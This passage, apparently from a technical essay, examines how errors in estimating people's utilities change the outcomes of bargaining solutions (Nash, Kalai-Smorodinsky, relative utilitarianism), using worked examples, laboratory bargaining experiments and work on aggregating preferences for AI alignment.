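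*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models paid annotators who compare pairs of AI responses. It treats the noise parameter as a measure of commitment, which is 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for one who answers at random. Numerical ratings do not supply a common scale either, because people use the same 0–100 scale differently, as *PEBS* (2026) observes.

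Ghosal and colleagues used simulated people in grid worlds to test the remedy of measuring each person's noise level in a task with a known reward. They collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions and fitted the noise level to that feedback. They then inferred an unknown reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, using the fitted noise level gave much better results than using the default level, and almost as good results as using the true level.

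Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who cannot estimate the noise well to assume too much of it, since assuming too little makes the algorithm overconfident about people's mistakes. This advice is sensible for a robot that serves one person. They scored their results by how much reward the robot would lose by acting on its inferences, and doubling all the inferred rewards does not change what the robot does, though it can change the outcome of bargaining. With plenty of data, assuming too much noise inflates a party's utilities, as happened to B, so in bargaining it is risky to assume either too much noise or too little.

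Response times might also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is stronger. A stronger preference and a higher threshold both make choices more consistent, but a stronger preference makes them faster and a higher threshold makes them slower, so response times can distinguish the two. To compare two people, though, we still have to assume that the evidence is equally noisy for both.

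There is also an argument for setting τ to 1 for everyone. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice should count equally for everybody. Measuring utility in units of noise comes close to this, because a difference that two people detect equally often gets the same value for both. On this view, B's doubled utility is not an error. But Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that the proposal requires people's perceptions to be comparable, which is far from obvious.

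### Rescaling from 0 to 1

The usual repair is to rescale each person's utilities so that her worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1. If an estimate doubles someone's utilities, it also doubles the gap between her best and worst outcomes, so rescaling removes the error. Adding up the rescaled utilities gives relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999) study in *Relative Utilitarianism*.

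Dhillon and Mertens proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for voting. Arrow required society's ranking of a set of options to depend only on how individuals rank those options. Dhillon and Mertens weakened the axioms mainly by dropping the part of this requirement that stops the strength of people's preferences from affecting society's ranking. To judge that strength from preferences alone, we have to look at how people compare those options with options outside the set.

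*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with an example from David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. If we know only how the children rank x and y, x wins by four to one. If we also know how each child would rank an outcome in which that child dies, we can see that the four children barely care about the extra toy.

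Peitler and Schlag also apply relative utilitarianism to bargaining. They consider only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and choose the one that maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i-d_i}{a_i-d_i}$$

where $a_i$ is party i's best-case value. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises these fractions, whereas relative utilitarianism adds them up. Peitler and Schlag prefer the sum because neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could come from an arbitrator who maximises expected utility. Under both solutions, a coin toss for the whole unit is better than giving it to A and better than giving it to B, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a gamble to both of its prizes. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that a coin toss is fairer than simply picking a winner.

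Rescaling makes the result depend on the extremes. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noting in 1951 that adding or removing an option that is worse for everyone than some other option can change the ranking of the rest. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that money has no best outcome, since more is always possible. They also cite Luce and Raiffa's objection that if a rich person and a poor person are gambling over one dollar, rescaling treats the dollar as equally important to both. Defenders of relative utilitarianism reply that fairness requires treating people's best outcomes as equal, whether or not people enjoy them equally. Even if they are right, someone still has to estimate how good the best outcome is compared with the others.

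The worst outcome can be just as hard to estimate. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) rescales rewards so that a person's best policy in an environment is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0. A commuter's worst policy might be to drive off the coast road into the sea, and her driving record does not show how bad she thinks that is. Suppose two drivers each value their best route at 10, but the analyst sets the worst outcome at −1,000 for one and −100 for the other. After rescaling, the first driver's preferences between real routes count for about a ninth as much as the second's. This does not affect Alamdari and colleagues' methods, which use only rankings. Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule avoids the problem by using the disagreement point as the zero.

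Peitler and Schlag's pricing example shows how much can depend on the best case. A monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government considers requiring a single price, which would be $30. Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers' willingness to pay exceeds what they pay, would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults, so the total would rise. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the product were free. On that measure, students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33, so the single price is worse if the groups are equally large. In a real market, the analyst would have to guess how much each group would take at a price of zero, because the monopolist never charges it. The conclusion here is fairly safe, because reversing it would require overstating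 the students' best case by a factor of about 2.5.

Using other features of the utility function to set its scale reduces the dependence on extremes, but there are several features to choose from. Amartya Sen objected to setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, because setting the worst to 0 and making the utilities sum to 1 is just as even-handed. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of utilities across options, which takes the intermediate options into account. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose equalising the value of a little extra consumption at the poverty line. This value seems easier to infer from behaviour, since many people make choices near that level.

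The choice of scaling method affects the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' weights on different criteria after scaling each stakeholder's weights so that the squares sum to 1, and notes that one could make the weights themselves sum to 1 instead. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. Urgency then gets about 2.4 times as much weight as survival under the first scaling and 3 times under the second.

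### Estimating the best case

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution needs best-case values too. A union's best case is a contract that leaves the employer no better off than a strike would. Employers rarely sign such contracts, so we can infer little from past deals about how much the union would value one.

Asking the union to compare contracts is of limited help in estimating its best-case value, because its favourite will win almost every comparison. If a contract wins 98 comparisons out of 100 against some alternative, the estimated difference in utility under the Boltzmann model with τ = 1 is ln 49, or about 3.9. At 99 wins the estimate is 4.6, and at 100 it is infinite. For two contracts that are about equally good, changing one answer in 100 moves the estimate by only about 0.04. An analyst can keep the estimate finite by assuming in advance that huge differences are unlikely, but the best-case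 value then depends heavily on that assumption.

Estimated best cases also tend to be too high. Suppose ten contracts are each worth 100 to the union, and the analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error whose mean is zero and whose standard deviation is 20. The highest of the ten estimates is about 131 on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. With two contracts, it would be about 111.

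To see how this affects a compromise, suppose a union and an employer can choose one of the following contracts or a lottery over them. The numbers are each side's true utility gains over a strike.

| Contract | Gain to employer | Gain to union |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's favourite | 100 | 0 |
| Lean | 95 | 50 |
| Generous | 70 | 80 |
| Union's favourite (ten equally good versions) | 0 | 100 |

The analyst overestimates the union's best-case value at 130 and gets everything else right. The next table gives the parties' true gains from the outcome that each solution selects, with the employer's gain first. The egalitarian and utilitarian results depend on the assumption that the two scales are comparable.

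| Solution | Best case correct | Best case overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 74.5, 74.5 | 64.5, 81.6 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 70, 80 | 95, 50 |
| Egalitarian | 74.5, 74.5 | 74.5, 74.5 |
| Utilitarian | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |

The error benefits the union under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The union now needs 1.3 times the employer's gain to get the same fraction of its supposed best case as the employer. The solution is a lottery that gives the union its favourite contract with about 8 per cent probability and the generous contract otherwise.

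Under relative utilitarianism, the same error makes the union lose 30 units. The rule divides the union's gains by 130 instead of 100, so the lean contract scores 0.95 + 0.38 = 1.33 and beats the generous one, which scores 0.70 + 0.62 = 1.32.

If the analyst overestimated both parties' best cases by the same percentage, neither result would change. The bias does the most harm when one party has more options near its best case than the other does, or when the analyst's data about those options are noisier for one party.

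The Nash solution depends on the best-case value only if the best case is the solution or part of a lottery that is the solution. Here, the union's favourite contract gives the employer nothing, so its Nash product is zero. A lottery between that contract and the generous contract would have a higher product than the generous contract alone only if the analyst put the union's best case above 160. Maximising an estimated product can still favour a deal whose value the analyst has overestimated. But the deals with the highest products are usually moderate, and negotiators are more likely to have chosen between such deals before.

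The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also don't depend on the best-case values in this example, but errors in scale can change them greatly. Of the solutions considered here, only Nash's is unaffected by both kinds of error.

### Should the best case matter?

Kalai and Smorodinsky would see ignoring the best case as a fault. They objected that under the Nash solution a party can lose when its opportunities improve. They would argue that if the union really could get a contract worth 130, a fair compromise should not leave it worse off. Their own solution gives it more. Peitler and Schlag also think that fairness depends on what each party could achieve, but their rule, relative utilitarianism, does worse by Kalai and Smorodinsky's standard. If the union's best case really rose from 100 to 130, the rule would choose the lean contract and the union would lose 30.

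This is a good argument for paying attention to true best-case values, but not for paying the union more because an analyst has overestimated its best case. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is therefore easier to defend when the parties have experienced outcomes close to their best case, as when two heirs divide an estate and each has lived in the house that both want. When the best-case values are extrapolated, the Nash solution is safer, even for someone who finds Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection convincing.

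## Errors in the curvature of utility

An analyst can rank every possible deal correctly for both parties and still get the Nash solution wrong, for example by recording √s for a party whose utility is s. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen unintentionally: fitting numerical utilities to comparisons, and writing a reward function by hand that gives frequent feedback in place of a rare, high-level goal. Both roughly preserve the order of the outcomes but distort the differences in utility between them.

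### What the Nash solution equalises

Let A get a share s of some good and B the rest, with utilities u(s) and v(1 − s). The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

$$\frac{u'(s)}{u(s)-d_A}=\frac{v'(1-s)}{v(1-s)-d_B}$$

Each side of the equation is a party's marginal utility (the utility of a little more of the good) divided by its utility gain so far. Errors in the scale of a party's utility cancel in this ratio.

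The ratio also measures how much risk a party would take for a slightly larger share. Suppose A has an offer of s and could hold out for s + h, at a risk q that the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile as long as q is less than about h times A's ratio. With an offer of half the good, a party with utility s has a ratio of 2, so it would accept up to about a 2 per cent chance of collapse for one more percentage point of the good. A party with utility √s has a ratio of 1 and would accept only about 1 per cent. The Nash solution is the split at which both parties would run the same risk for the same small improvement.

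### How far an error moves the split

Call the common value of the two ratios at the correct solution ρ, and suppose that the analyst's estimates of them are off by fractions ε_A and ε_B. Giving A a little more of the good, Δs, lowers A's ratio because A's gain grows and its marginal utility falls. The proportional drop is (ρ + r_A)Δs, where r_A = −u″/u′ is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, the standard measure of risk aversion. B's ratio rises by (ρ + r_B)Δs for the same reasons in reverse. The two estimated ratios are equal again when these changes offset the errors, so

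$$\Delta s\approx\frac{\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B}{2\rho+r_A+r_B}$$

If both utilities are linear and the correct split is even, ρ is 2 and both r's are zero, so the shift is a quarter of the error. Overestimating A's ratio by 10 per cent gives A about 2.5 percentage points too much. Equal percentage errors in the two parties' ratios cancel.

Misreading A's utility as √s halves A's ratio. The formula gives a fall in A's share from 0.5 to 0.375, but the exact share is 1/3, as we found earlier, because the formula is accurate only for small errors. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, gets the same split of one third to two thirds in an equivalent example with two goods. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 0.382, as before.

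Gupta and colleagues supply a second example, which we can picture as two people choosing a meeting place on a road one kilometre long. A lives at 0 and B at 1. Meeting at x costs A x² and costs B (x − 1)², and failing to agree costs each of them 1. Both solutions put the meeting at the midpoint. Now let the analyst square A's cost, making it x⁴. A still prefers every nearer place to every farther one, but Gupta and colleagues point out that both solutions leave the midpoint. Solving for the new positions gives about 0.596 for Nash and 0.618 for Kalai-Smorodinsky, both farther from A's home. (The sensitivity formula predicts 0.59 for Nash.)

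The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is steadier than the Nash solution in the first example and less steady in the second. It moves by 0.118 in both, whereas the Nash solution moves by 0.167 in the first and 0.096 in the second. The formula shows why the Nash solution's movement differs. In the road example, both parties are truly risk averse, with r equal to 2 at the midpoint, so their ratios change quickly and a small move is enough to offset the error.

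The Nash solution is most sensitive to errors when failing to agree would be disastrous for both sides. Suppose a strike would cost a union and an employer each ten times the amount they are arguing about. With linear utilities, the union's gain over a strike is s + 10 and the employer's is 11 − s, so ρ is only about 0.095. A 1 per cent error in one ratio moves the split by about 5 percentage points. If the analyst assumes the union's utility is the square root of its gain, the Nash solution gives the union none of the disputed amount.

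| Example | Error about A | Nash shift against A | Kalai-Smorodinsky shift against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing one unit | Utility s read as √s | 0.167 | 0.118 |
| Meeting on the road | Cost x² read as x⁴ | 0.096 | 0.118 |
| Ruinous strike (A is the union) | Gain read as its square root | 0.500 | 0.163 |

The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the same in the first two rows because each party's largest gain is 1. On the road, the utilitarian solution moves by 0.090.

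### Why it costs a party to look risk averse

All three errors hurt A by making it look more risk averse than it is. This follows from theorems that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate them in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*: if we replace one party with another who is more averse to every gamble, the opponent does better under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

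To see why, we can set A's utility to 0 for no deal and 1 for its best case. Making A more risk averse means replacing u with φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave. If φ(u) also runs from 0 to 1, it lies above u everywhere in between. At the old Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A therefore seems to have a larger fraction of its best case than B has, and must give some up. The Nash solution depends on A's marginal utility divided by its gain in utility. At any point, a concave curve that starts at zero is flatter than the straight line from zero to that point, so φ′(u) is less than φ(u)/u. This lowers A's ratio and therefore its share.

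This argument applies even if the risk aversion isn't real. If an analyst overestimates the curvature of A's utility, the Nash solution shifts part of A's share to B. A party that understands this has a reason to act less risk-averse than it is.

### The gambles that matter

An analyst cannot observe a party's attitude to every gamble, and leaving out a few can reverse the result. Rausser and Simon illustrate this with a bargainer who desperately needs some agreement but hardly cares which. A worker whose visa depends on getting a job could be in this position. Suppose his utility rises from 0 to 0.9 as his share of the surplus goes from nothing to a tenth, and then rises linearly to 1 as he gets the rest. Against an employer with linear utility, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give him exactly a tenth.

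The desperate worker is risk neutral about gambles between jobs that all leave him with at least a tenth. If we offer him only these gambles, he chooses just as a worker whose utility is linear throughout would, and that worker would get half. A third worker, with utility √s, turns down many gambles that the desperate worker accepts. Her choices make her look like the weaker negotiator, but she gets more than he does, with a third under Nash and 0.382 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

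Rausser and Simon conclude that a bargainer's toughness depends on aversion to gambles that might end in no deal or in something barely better. For the Nash solution, they prove that comparing two bargainers' risk attitudes over the range from no deal up to the original solution is enough to determine who is tougher. Their risk attitudes among better outcomes can differ in any way without changing the result.

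This is a problem for inference from ordinary records, since people seldom take documented gambles on losing everything they are negotiating for. In most gambles we can observe, every outcome is tolerable. An analyst who fits one smooth curve to them and extends it down to no deal is guessing at the part of the curve that determines the Nash solution. We would learn more from asking the worker a few direct questions than from a long record of such gambles. For the Nash solution, we could ask how large a risk of no deal he would accept for a slightly higher wage. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, we could ask what chance of his best case, with no deal otherwise, he would find as good as the current offer.

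### When the deal itself is a gamble

The theorem of Kihlstrom and colleagues applies to bargaining over riskless outcomes. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) found that risk aversion can help a party when the deal could turn out worse for it than no deal. The more a party dislikes that risk, the better the terms it needs before it will agree.

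For example, let A and B divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning $16 instead of $4, in a separate draw for each party, and if they fail to agree both get $5 for certain. A party that signs may therefore end up a dollar worse off than if it had refused. If we set each party's utility to 0 for $4 and 1 for $16, its utility from a deal is its share of the tickets. Its disagreement utility, k, is the utility of $5 on that scale. The Nash solution gives A a share of

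$$p=\frac{1+k_A-k_B}{2}$$

If B is risk neutral, k_B is 1/12, or about 0.083. If A's utility is the square root of the money, k_A is about 0.118, and A gets 51.7 per cent of the tickets. If the two smaller amounts are swapped, so that losing the lottery pays $5 and no deal pays $4, a player who signs can no longer end up with less than no deal would pay. A's share then drops to 47.9 per cent.

An analyst who exaggerates A's risk aversion would therefore help A in the first game and hurt it in the second. Greater risk aversion can help a bargainer only if the agreement itself is risky. When two companies settle a lawsuit for a certain sum to avoid a risky trial, the more risk-averse company is more eager to avoid the trial and so accepts worse terms.

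In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) tested a related case in the laboratory. One player negotiated a fixed payment from an uncertain sum, and the other kept the rest. The players who bore the risk obtained a premium for it, as the idea of compensation suggests. But the less risk-averse among them gained the most, contrary to theory.

### Risk of breakdown or cost of delay

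Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, object to the standard result by asking why attitudes to risk should affect the division of a dollar when the division itself involves no risk. One answer, which they attribute to Alvin Roth, is that each bargainer faces a "strategic risk" that the talks will fail. They reply that Nash's model does not include the probabilities of failure.

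In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) add such probabilities to the earlier model in which two players take turns proposing a split. In one version, the talks may break down after each rejection. In the other, they cannot break down, but the players prefer to agree sooner. Both versions lead to a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, but the two solutions use different utilities, because the utilities must reflect whatever gives the players a reason to settle.

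Take the version with breakdowns first. Let q be the probability of a breakdown after a rejection, and let both players get zero if one happens. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept. If A's share is s_A when A proposes and s_B when B proposes, then

$$u(s_B)=(1-q)\,u(s_A),\qquad v(1-s_A)=(1-q)\,v(1-s_B)$$

Combining the equations gives u(s_A)v(1 − s_A) = u(s_B)v(1 − s_B), so the two proposals have the same Nash product. They lie on either side of the division that maximises it and approach that division as q shrinks. Each player compares a certain share with a chance of a larger one, so u and v have to be the utilities that describe their choices between gambles.

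When players discount delayed agreements, a discount factor replaces 1 − q and the algebra is the same. But the utilities must now describe how the players trade off a share today against a larger share later. Suppose A is risk neutral but discounts the future at twice B's rate r, so A values a share s after a delay t at $e^{-2rt}s$. Taking the square root preserves A's ranking of present and future shares and gives $e^{-rt}\sqrt{s}$, which has B's discount rate. A's utility for this negotiation is therefore √s. If B's utility is linear, A gets a third.

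A different A might be exactly as patient as B and value delayed sums in proportion to their size, but make choices between gambles that fit √s. If the parties agree because they want to avoid delay, this A gets half. An analyst who inferred utilities from gambles would reverse the two results, giving half to the impatient A and a third to the patient one.

The analyst therefore has to know the kind of negotiation before choosing the data. For a strike that costs both sides money every day, the relevant data are choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. For a house buyer who haggles while rival buyers view the property, insurance purchases and other choices under risk are more informative. A Boltzmann model fitted to choices between immediate, certain outcomes doesn't measure how people weigh delay or risk.

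The effect of risk aversion can also depend on how the talks are conducted. Martin Osborne analysed a simple model in which bargainers are unsure about each other and each waits for the other to give in. In this model, a player's greater risk aversion may hurt the opponent, and a player may gain by seeming more risk averse than he is. The theorem about Nash's solution is therefore a less reliable guide to how real negotiators fare, though it reliably shows how a curvature error changes the formula's result.

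### People who weigh probabilities

Expected utility theory explains caution about gambles by the curvature of utility. In Yaari's dual theory, which Volij and Winter apply to bargaining, utility is linear in money and people are cautious because they distort probabilities. A person who treats a chance p of winning as a smaller chance g(p) will turn down fair gambles even though every extra dollar is worth the same to her.

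The two explanations can fit the same answers. Suppose that A's utility for a certain share s is s, but A weights a chance p as p². A chance p of the whole unit is then as good to A as a certain share of p², so an even chance of the whole is as good as a certain quarter. An analyst who assumes expected utility will conclude that a share of p² has utility p, so A's utility function is √s. If B is risk-neutral, the Nash solution based on that function gives A a third, while the correct Nash solution is an even split.

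Volij and Winter prove in general that if both bargainers are risk averse in Yaari's sense, making one of them more risk averse does not change the Nash split of the money. If both are risk loving, the solution is a lottery, and a player who becomes more risk loving does worse. Greater risk aversion therefore helps a player in this case, whereas in the usual theorem it hurts.

They obtain matching results when impatience drives the talks, but very different ones when the risk of breakdown does. In the second case, the analyst's mistaken √s still predicts A's share well, because A counts a 1 per cent risk of breakdown as nearly 2 per cent, accepts less to avoid it, and ends up with about a third in the alternating-offers game. But an arbitrator who wanted Nash's compromise between the parties' actual preferences would be wrong to award A a third.

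### Bargaining experiments

Experimenters need to control curvature to test how it affects real bargaining. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had ten pairs of students divide 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. If utility is linear in money, Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the one-cent player and 20 to the two-cent player, so each received 40 cents. Since the students' utilities for money were unknown, a defender of Nash's solution could still attribute this result to unobserved curvature.

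Roth and Malouf removed that possibility in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing, as she would after a disagreement. With only two possible payoffs, a player's expected utility is her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. Nash's solution therefore gives each player half the tickets, however large the prizes are.

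The players communicated anonymously through computer terminals and played four games each against different opponents. Some knew both prizes and others only their own. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, report the average difference between the two players' percentages of the tickets:

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
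|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 and $1.00 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1.00 and $1.00 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly, as Nash's solution predicts. When both prizes were known and unequal, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets, about 67 per cent in the third game, where 75 per cent would have equalised the expected money. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that the agreements clustered around two points, the even split of the tickets and the even split of the expected money.

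A later experiment by Roth and Murnighan gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied what each knew about the prizes. The second cluster appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most common, at 33 per cent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and was unaware that the $20 player did not.

These results are a problem for anyone who infers the curvature of utility from past deals. An analyst who took the 67:33 split for a Nash solution and assumed linear utility for the player with the smaller prize would conclude that the other player's utility was almost exactly the square root of her share of the tickets. But the design rules out any such curvature. The apparent risk aversion comes from an idea of fairness, or of which demands are credible, that Nash's model leaves out.

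The lottery design has its own weakness, because people may not treat tickets as they treat money. In *Fairness and risk in ultimatum bargaining*, Hyndman and Walker (2022) had one person propose a split that the other could only accept or reject. Proposers offered a smaller percentage of lottery tickets than of money, but responders demanded a larger percentage.

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker went on to test the effect of risk aversion itself. According to Roth, they first measured it through choices such as $5 for certain or a gamble between $16 and $4. They then paired more risk-averse players with less risk-averse ones in two lottery games. Failing to agree paid more than losing the lottery in the first game and less in the second. Nash's solution predicts that the more risk-averse player does better in the first game than in the second.

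The experiment confirmed this prediction, but the effect was smaller than some of the effects of information about prizes in earlier experiments. The abstract of the working paper, *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985), calls the confirmation modest. The stakes were too low to produce a much larger effect. With the $16, $5 and $4 payoffs of the earlier example, a player's share changes by less than 4 percentage points between the two games, even if that player has square-root utility and the opponent is risk neutral. Knowing both prizes had moved the split in the third game about 17 percentage points from an even division.

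## Inferring the disagreement point

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all measure gains from the disagreement point, so an analyst has to know how much each party would value having no deal. This is harder to infer than the value of a deal, partly because "no deal" can mean several things.

### What happens without a deal

Suppose a new contract between a union and an employer is worth 100 units, which they can split however they like, and both have linear utility. The fallback could be any of the following.

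| Fallback | Utility to union | Utility to employer |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo: the old contract continues | 45 | 25 |
| Breakdown of talks: a strike | 0 | 0 |
| Best outside options: the workers take other jobs and the employer hires replacements | 20 | 40 |
| Carried-out threats: a strike and a consumer boycott | −10 | −50 |

With these numbers, the Nash solution gives the union 60, 50, 40 or 70 units, depending on the fallback.

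The right disagreement point for predicting an agreement depends on why the parties want to settle. If they take turns proposing a split and settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they get while the dispute lasts. That could be the terms of the old contract if it stays in force during the talks, or strike pay for the workers and lost sales for the firm if it doesn't. If they settle because the talks might collapse, the disagreement point is what they would get after a collapse.

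When a party can leave the talks whenever it likes, its outside option sets a minimum on what it gets and otherwise has no effect. Suppose that both sides get nothing during a strike, so that without outside options they would split the 100 units evenly. If the employer could get 40 from replacement workers, it would have no reason to leave a negotiation that will give it 50. The union knows this and still gets 50. If replacements were worth 60, the union would have to offer the employer 60 and would keep 40. An analyst who used the outside options (20 for the union and 60 for the employer) as the disagreement point would instead give the union 30.

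Threats make the fallback something the parties choose. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to cover them. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments together determine the disagreement point. In our example, the union's share is

$$\frac{100+d_U-d_E}{2}$$

where d_U and d_E are the union's and the employer's disagreement utilities. The union therefore wants to make the difference d_U − d_E as large as possible, even if this lowers d_U. A boycott that costs the union 10 and the employer 50 is worth threatening, because it raises the union's share from 50 to 70. The employer has the opposite aim and will look for threats that hurt the union more than itself.

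With more than two parties, groups can make threats too. In the model in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of players chooses a joint threat before a settlement rule determines the outcome. Three players form 7 sets and ten players form 1,023, so inferring every threat soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows.

An arbitrator might know exactly what each side could threaten and still refuse to take it into account. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people would not bargain from a starting point that includes the results of predation and coercion. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for solutions that reward threats less, but presents the problem as open. If the parties are dividing something that neither of them owns, an even split is another natural disagreement point. The arbitrator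 cannot work out which of these options is fair from data about the parties' behaviour.

### Why records rarely show the fallback

When a negotiation succeeds, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Threats are especially hard to observe, since one that works never has to be carried out. Outside options are hard to observe too, because people seldom publicise the job offers they turned down. The status quo is the easiest fallback to observe, so analysts may use it as the disagreement point even when the real alternative is a strike or a boycott.

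Failed negotiations are not a representative sample for estimating the disagreement point, because parties with good fallbacks are more willing to let talks fail. Suppose half of all unions would get 40 from a strike and half would get 0. If the first group strikes in 20 per cent of negotiations and the second in 5 per cent, the average payoff across strikes is 32, whereas the average fallback across all unions is 20. An analyst who estimated the typical fallback from observed strikes would overstate it by 60 per cent.

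The agreements themselves contain some information about the fallback, but extracting it requires an assumption about which bargaining solution the parties followed.

### The constant that comparisons leave out

Even when everyone agrees on what the fallback is, comparisons between deals do not show how good the fallback is. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one deal over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. If we add 100 to the utility of every deal and leave the fallback's utility fixed, the choice probabilities stay the same, but the Nash product changes.

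In the proof of Theorem 3.9, Skalse and colleagues show why more data do not help. We can compare every complete trajectory with a single reference trajectory and work out how much better or worse each one is, but the answers don't determine the value of the reference. As we saw, comparing fragments does fix the zero, because a single step can be compared with no steps at all. But it is hard to imagine asking a union such a question, and doing nothing for zero steps is not the same as going on strike, so we would still need to work out the value of the strike.

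Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) faced the missing constant in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which presents a method for training one AI system on comparisons from several parties. They estimate a separate reward function for each party, then choose the policy with the highest product of expected rewards. Instead of including a disagreement point in this Nash objective, they add a fixed constant C₀ to everyone's rewards, large enough to make every value positive. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels from every comparison, that other values may select other policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the C₀ they fixed.

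Adding C₀ has the same effect as setting every party's disagreement utility to −C₀. To see how much this can matter, suppose two parties must choose between an outcome worth 4 to the first and 0 to the second, and a compromise worth 1.5 to each. The products are

$$(4+C_0)(0+C_0)=C_0^2+4C_0$$

$$(1.5+C_0)^2=C_0^2+3C_0+2.25$$

The first product is larger when C₀ is above 2.25, and the second when it is below.

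| C₀ | Product for (4, 0) | Product for (1.5, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | Compromise |
| 1 | 5 | 6.25 | Compromise |
| 2.25 | 14.06 | 14.06 | Tie |
| 4 | 32 | 30.25 | (4, 0) |
| 100 | 10,400 | 10,302.25 | (4, 0) |

When C₀ is 0, the second party gains nothing over no deal from the first outcome, so the product is zero and that outcome is ruled out. When C₀ is 100, no deal is a disaster for both parties, and the second party gains 100 from the first outcome and 101.5 from the second. The product then barely depends on how unequal the outcomes are.

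More generally, the product of $x_1+C_0$ and $x_2+C_0$ is

$$x_1x_2+C_0(x_1+x_2)+C_0^2$$

The last term is the same for every outcome. As C₀ grows, the middle term dominates the first, so the rule approaches the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities.

The constant makes no difference to an example that Zhong and colleagues use to motivate their method. Two parties have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to the party that likes it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 1/2 to both. The compromise's product is larger by exactly 0.25 whatever C₀ is, because all three options have the same sum. The constant matters when a compromise has a lower total utility than the favourites, as compromises often do.

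The requirement that all values be positive also limits the choice of C₀. Zhong and colleagues assume a bound on the absolute value of any reward before they add the constant, and C₀ must exceed that bound. If the values in the table are such rewards, the bound is at least 4, so C₀ is above 4 and the compromise always loses. A better compromise, worth 1.8 to each party, would win for any C₀ below 8.1. An analyst who is unsure how large rewards can be might choose a loose bound as a precaution, which would force C₀ up and make the rule more utilitarian.

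Fixing C₀ in advance also means that the Nash solution is no longer immune to errors in scale. Suppose C₀ is 3, so the products are 21 for the first outcome and 20.25 for the compromise. If the analyst gets the second party's noise level wrong and doubles its utilities, the compromise appears to be worth 1.5 to the first party and 3 to the second. Its product rises to 27, and it is chosen over the first outcome. This could not happen with a properly estimated disagreement point, because the error would also double the second party's disagreement utility.

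Using the same constant for everyone is a further assumption. The comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each party, and when the constants are large, the Nash rule approximately maximises

$$\frac{x_1}{C_1}+\frac{x_2}{C_2}$$

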